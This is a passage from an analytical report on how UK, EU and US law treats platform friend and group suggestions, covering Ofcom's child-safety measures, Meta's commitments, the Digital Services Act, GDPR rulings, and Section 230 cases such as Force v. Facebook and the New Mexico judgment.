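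The Act requires companies to reduce the risk of illegal harm, but the code does not ban these suggestions outright. The UK government's *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes* explains that a company that takes the measures in a code counts as having met the corresponding duties. A company may protect children in another way, but it must then show that its method satisfies the Act. If it fails, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

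Meta did not adopt the measure at first. In May 2026, fourteen months after the code took effect, Ofcom's *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* reported that Meta had still not committed to it, and called the measure "key to protecting children from strangers online". By then, Snap had agreed to stop encouraging children to add people they don't know, according to CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026). The Record noted that Snapchat's new protections would apply only in the UK.

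On 7 December 2026 Ofcom announced that Meta had agreed to three changes for users aged 13 to 17 on Facebook and Instagram. Turkey's state news agency described them in Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de çocukların sosyal medya hesapları, diğer kullanıcıların arkadaş listelerinde görünmeyecek*:

1. A teenager's account will not be visible in other people's connection lists.
2. Other people will not be able to see whom a teenager follows or who follows the teenager.
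3. Meta will stop suggesting teenagers' accounts to other users and will stop suggesting accounts to teenagers.

According to KBY Technologies' *Meta to Hide UK Teens' Friend Lists on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Meta will make the first changes on 18 December and end the suggestions in mid-February 2027. Ofcom will check whether Meta keeps to the timetable.

The changes work better together than separately. If Meta only hid the lists, a stranger who had persuaded one girl to accept him could still find her friends among his suggestions, and if it only stopped the suggestions, he could still find them in her list.

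Reports differ on which suggestions Meta will switch off. KBY Technologies writes that Meta will stop suggesting strangers to teenagers, which would still let it suggest classmates. Anadolu Ajansı writes that Meta will stop suggesting anyone to teenagers. That is closer to Ofcom's measure, which makes no exception for people who know each other. If Anadolu Ajansı is right, Meta has promised more in Britain than the New Mexico court ordered, since the court did not stop the company from suggesting adults to teenagers.

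Platforms can apply protections for children only to users they identify as children. The 2025 code relied on platforms' existing ways of identifying them, and Ofcom later proposed stronger age checks. On 16 November 2026 it sent the government further amendments that affect the defaults for children, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Defaults protections for minors in Office of Communications updated illegal content codes*. In June 2026 the government announced a more drastic plan to block platforms from offering social media to under-16s (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, 2026). If that ban works, Meta's commitments will mainly matter to 16- and 17-year-olds.

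### What the European Union requires

The European Union has no equivalent ban. Its Digital Services Act makes platforms explain their recommender systems, offer alternatives to them and assess their risks. The Act defines a recommender system as an automated system that suggests "specific information" to users or controls how prominently it is displayed. A system that suggests profiles or groups should fit that definition.

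Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms the main factors behind their recommendations and why some count for more than others. Meta's lists of signals for People You May Know provide much of this information. The article doesn't require exact weights, so a platform can comply without disclosing enough for outsiders to calculate whom it would suggest.

Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their interests or behaviour. A model like VK's, which predicts whom a user will add, clearly fits this definition.

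It is less clear whether counting mutual friends is profiling. The count uses personal data, but a platform could argue that it only describes the network and doesn't evaluate anyone. A regulator could answer that the platform counts mutual friends in order to predict whom the user knows. Suggesting the same popular accounts to everyone would avoid the question of profiling, but it wouldn't help anyone find a former classmate, and it would send more followers to accounts that already have many. The most useful alternative for friend suggestions may be a setting that turns them off.

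In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed not based on profiling and to stop overriding that choice. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought the case, which concerned feeds. But Article 38 of the Digital Services Act covers every recommender system on a very large platform, so a similar claim about People You May Know is possible.

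Very large platforms must also assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and children. Article 34 requires platforms to examine their recommender systems, and Article 35 lists changes to those systems as a possible remedy. Such an assessment should reveal problems like the one Facebook found with extremist groups in 2016. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching these duties.

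Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that are accessible to children to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to do this. They recommend making children's accounts private by default and preventing others from adding a child to a group without the child's explicit consent. They also advise platforms to rely more on what children say they want to see than on records of their behaviour. A platform that did so would be less likely to assume that a child who accepted several strangers as friends wants to meet more. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with Article 28.

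The Commission has not yet brought a major case centred on friend or group suggestions. It opened proceedings against Meta in May 2024, partly over the default privacy settings for minors in its recommender systems. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X to the site's recommender systems, including the move to one based on Grok. The following month it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its highly personalised recommendations among other features. The decision on researchers' access could matter most for suggestions, because outsiders without internal data have had to rely on a few test accounts or paid panels.

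### European data protection and other people's contacts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people in an address book whether or not they have an account. A platform needs a lawful basis for using their details, and a user can't consent on behalf of all her contacts. The platform must usually also tell people when it gets their data from someone else.

Belgium's data protection authority applied these rules to Twoo, a social network that helped users invite their contacts, and fined its owner €50,000 in 2020. The authority accepted that a platform might have a legitimate interest in checking which contacts were already members, provided it then deleted the details of those who were not. This would allow ordinary contact matching but not the long-term records that Canada's regulator found at Facebook.

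Ireland's data protection regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, partly because the company had not properly informed non-users about its use of their data. WhatsApp had hashed their phone numbers into shortened codes, but European regulators decided that the codes were still personal data because the company could link them to individuals. WhatsApp challenged the decision in court. If the regulators' view stands, a platform can't avoid its duties to non-users just by hashing their numbers.

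Stricter rules apply to data that reveal someone's health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules also cover information that reveals such a trait indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish their partners' names, from which readers could infer sexual orientation.

That ruling could apply to the psychiatrist's patients whom Facebook suggested to one another. If a platform's matches effectively list a doctor's patients, and it shows those patients to one another, a court might well decide that it has used health data, even if the platform objects that it only matched a phone number and didn't know whose it was. The platform would then need explicit consent or another narrow exception. The snowboarder could consent only to the use of his own data, so his consent would not allow Facebook to reveal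 the man with the walker. No European court has settled how the ruling applies to friend suggestions, so this is an argument from a related case.

### Section 230 and the platform's own act

In the United States, people harmed by a suggestion usually have to sue, and the first obstacle is often Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a man posts a threat on Facebook, his victim can sue him but generally not Facebook.

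A friend suggestion is harder to classify. The man supplied his own name and photograph, but he didn't ask Facebook to show them to a particular girl, and she didn't ask to see them. Facebook chose to suggest him to her. Its liability depends largely on whether that choice counts as part of publishing his profile or as Facebook's own conduct.

In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated suggesting groups to users as publishing. Wesley Greer had used Experience Project, a site where people discussed their lives in groups. He posted in a heroin group asking where he could buy the drug, and the site emailed him when a dealer replied. The heroin contained fentanyl, and Greer died. His mother argued that the site had analysed users' posts to steer them towards such groups. The judges ruled that the site's recommendations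 and notifications were neutral tools to help people communicate. The site had treated the heroin group like every other group and had written none of the posts.

A recommendation system can be neutral in the sense that it applies the same rule to every group, and still predict very different results for different users. Experience Project's method may have treated heroin and gardening groups alike, but a recommendation based on Greer's posts still reflected a prediction of what Greer would want.

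About three weeks before that decision, the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, had ruled on friend suggestions in *Force v. Facebook*. The victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook had helped Hamas by introducing its supporters to one another. The court held, by two votes to one, that Section 230 barred the claims. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided which readers should see which material, and that arranging other people's information to suit a reader doesn't make it the publisher's own, even when an algorithm does the arranging very well.

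Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented on this point. He thought that when Facebook suggests a friend or a group, it sends its own message that the user would like them. It also creates a new real-world connection, which publishers don't ordinarily do. A newspaper prints a letter for all its readers, but it doesn't introduce one of them to the person who wrote it. Katzmann would have let the families try to prove their claims about suggestions, while keeping Facebook's immunity for hosting Hamas's posts.

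The majority reasonably replied that nearly everything on a large platform reaches users through some choice about who should see it. If every such choice were the platform's own act, Section 230 would protect only a site that displayed posts in no particular order. Katzmann's argument is easier to limit if it applies to introductions and not to the ordering of posts, and he did focus largely on the connections Facebook created.

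### Whether a recommendation is speech

The Supreme Court agreed to consider algorithmic recommendations in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but in 2023 it resolved the case without interpreting Section 230. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about state laws on how platforms moderate posts, the Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's selection and arrangement of posts under its own standards as expression.

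The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, relied on this in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died after attempting the challenge. The court reasoned that if a platform's selection of content is its own expression, that selection is not just information from someone else. It therefore held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from claims about the recommendation.

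Plaintiffs who use *Anderson* to overcome Section 230 immunity may give the platform a First Amendment defence, because the decision treats recommendations as the platform's own speech. Whether that defence succeeds may depend on how the system works. In *Moody* the Supreme Court expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. When Instagram suggests a girl to a man because he has followed several others, it is hard to see what opinion Meta is expressing. But that also weakens the reasoning in *Anderson*, which depended on the recommendation being TikTok's expression. A court could avoid both problems by treating the introduction of one user to another as conduct rather than speech.

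The Ninth Circuit took the same approach in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025) as in *Dyroff*. A 15-year-old boy had joined Grindr, a dating app for gay men, by saying he was an adult. The app matched him with four men, who raped him. He argued that Grindr had designed a defective product that brought children together with predators. The court said the app's matching features were neutral, like those in *Dyroff*. It also said Grindr could meet the duty he proposed only by monitoring users' posts and preventing adults from communicating with minors.

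This reasoning is less convincing when a platform already believes that a user is a child. The platform could remove her from adults' suggestions without reading anyone's messages. Grindr's case was harder because the boy had lied about his age, and a duty to discover the lie is closer to a duty to examine what users provide.

### The New Mexico court's answer

New Mexico's courts use the Ninth Circuit's test for immunity. A defendant is immune if it runs an interactive computer service, if the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and if someone else provided the information. In the state's case against Meta, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court focused mainly on whether the duty Meta allegedly broke arose from its role as a publisher.

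Judge Biedscheid found no binding precedent on similar facts, so he relied on *Anderson* and two other cases from outside the state. Nevada's highest court had allowed a claim that TikTok deliberately designed its app to be addictive to young users. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the Ninth Circuit had let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and had allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. Judge Biedscheid concluded that Section 230 did not apply because New Mexico sought to hold Meta responsible for the effects of its designs and features rather than for what users had posted.

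The judge also adopted a comparison from Meta's lawyers, who had likened the company to a polluting factory to argue that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but not to close. In his version, the platforms are the factory, the posts and advertisements are its products, and the exploitation of children and the psychological harm are the pollution. An order to stop suggesting children to strangers then resembles an order to stop the factory's emissions, because Meta can still publish every child's posts.

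The judge's reasoning is vulnerable on appeal. The judgment's section on immunity doesn't discuss *Dyroff*, *Force* or *Grindr*, the three cases closest to friend suggestions, and in two of them the Ninth Circuit applied its own approach and reached the opposite result. Neither Snapchat's speed filter nor TikTok's addictive features introduced one user to another. One defense of the ruling is that Snapchat's filter and Meta's suggestions could both do harm even if nobody had posted anything unlawful. Meta could, for example, suggest a predator whose profile contains only his name and a photograph of his dog.

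Higher courts have so far not decided how far Section 230 protects platforms from liability. On 10 August 2026, four days after the New Mexico judgment, the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an early appeal by Meta in the federal litigation over social media addiction. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the court refused because Section 230 can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that about 2,400 lawsuits could therefore continue without a ruling on how far the defence extends. This matters because plaintiffs who get past the early stages can obtain internal documents like those that showed how often Instagram suggested minors to groomers.

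Meta has asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada decision that let the state's attorney general pursue similar claims, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). The company relies on Section 230 and the First Amendment.

### Proving that the suggestion caused the harm

A plaintiff who overcomes Section 230 still has to prove causation. On 23 November 2026, New York's highest court voted four to three to dismiss lawsuits over the racist murder of ten people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). The survivors and the victims' relatives had argued that social media companies used addictive designs and extreme content to radicalise the gunman.

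A majority of New York's highest court held that the Buffalo murders were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how Meta, Google and Reddit designed their platforms, and didn't decide whether Section 230 protected the companies. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, emphasises a footnote that limits the ruling to unusual facts, in which the platforms' features had allegedly harmed the gunman rather than the plaintiffs themselves. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, had little doubt that young users could allege a sufficient link between a platform's design and their own mental health.

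Someone injured by a member of an extremist group would face the same problem. Even if Facebook had suggested the group to the attacker, the plaintiff would have to show that he joined because of the suggestion, that the group changed him and that violence was a foreseeable result. The studies of extremist groups can't establish any of this for a particular attacker. A child whom Instagram suggested to a groomer would have far fewer causal steps to prove. The groomer still chose to commit the crime, but Meta's staff had identified that danger in 2019, so the company would struggle to argue that the crime was unforeseeable.

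New Mexico's case was easier to prove because the state sued over a public nuisance. It had to show that Meta contributed substantially to a widespread harm, but not that a particular suggestion had injured a particular child. The judge added that Meta remained responsible even though other companies and social conditions had also contributed.

### Bans, risk assessments and damages

Lawmakers can ban a type of suggestion, require companies to assess the risks, or let victims claim damages. A ban is the easiest to check. Ofcom can create test accounts for teenagers and see whether Instagram suggests them to anyone, without having to prove that a suggestion harmed somebody. A ban also prevents the company from accepting more risk for the sake of growth. But it removes good suggestions too, and it suits only cases where regulators can define the danger in advance. A rule against suggesting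 children to strangers is workable, but a rule against suggesting groups that will become extremist isn't. Facebook had trouble keeping even its much simpler promise not to suggest political groups.

Risk assessment can cover dangers that nobody has yet defined, and the company doing it has the best data, but the company is also judging its own work. Britain uses risk assessment alongside its code. In October 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instants, an Instagram feature, before launching it (Ofcom, 2026). Such an investigation can show that a company failed to look for a problem, but even a thorough assessment may lead to a weak remedy. Assessments of suggestions would be more useful if regulators required specific figures, such as the share of minors among the accounts suggested to adults whom children have blocked.

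Damages make harm a financial cost to the platform. In the earlier invented example, for every million suggestions, ranking candidate C above candidate B gained 18,000 friendships and caused 10,000 cases of serious harm. Suppose one victim in 200 sues successfully and receives $1 million. The company would then pay $50 million, or about $2,800 for each extra friendship, and would stop suggesting people like C. If only one suggestion in 100,000 caused serious harm, it would expect to pay $50,000, or about $2.80 for each extra friendship, which some companies might accept. If Section 230 bars the claims, the company pays no damages in either case.

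Compensation also comes too late for the victim, and many victims never learn that a suggestion was involved. Flora learned how her harasser had found her name only because he told her. Large public lawsuits can partly make up for these problems. In August 2026, Meta settled a US lawsuit by agreeing to pay more than $17 billion and make substantial changes to reduce harm to teenagers, according to *Meta commits to make platforms less harmful, but questions remain over implementation* (Benjamin, 2026).

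Opponents of liability worry that it would suppress lawful speech. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) opposes such liability. A platform that could be sued over any group it suggested would have good reason to suggest only groups that carry little legal risk. It would probably stop suggesting support groups for drug users along with groups where people sell drugs, because telling them apart would be expensive. People who need a support group but don't know its name would lose a way to find it. This objection is much weaker against a narrow ban on suggesting children to adults, because the ban would delete no posts and adults could still search for a child they know.

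Rules that apply to only one company can also distort competition. The New Mexico court left features such as autoplay and infinite scroll to lawmakers, partly because restricting them for one company could harm it unfairly and possibly violate the First Amendment. The court also expected strict age checks on Meta alone to send users to other platforms. Meta made a similar point when it settled in August and called on TikTok and YouTube to accept the same changes.

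A rule for the whole industry avoids that unfairness but can protect the largest companies from new competitors. Most British teenagers already have their friends on Instagram or Snapchat and will lose little when the suggestions stop. A new platform has to help its first users find each other, and under Ofcom's measure it can't suggest teenagers to one another if its grooming risk is high. It could still let them search by name or share an invitation link, which is slower but lets teenagers choose whom to meet.
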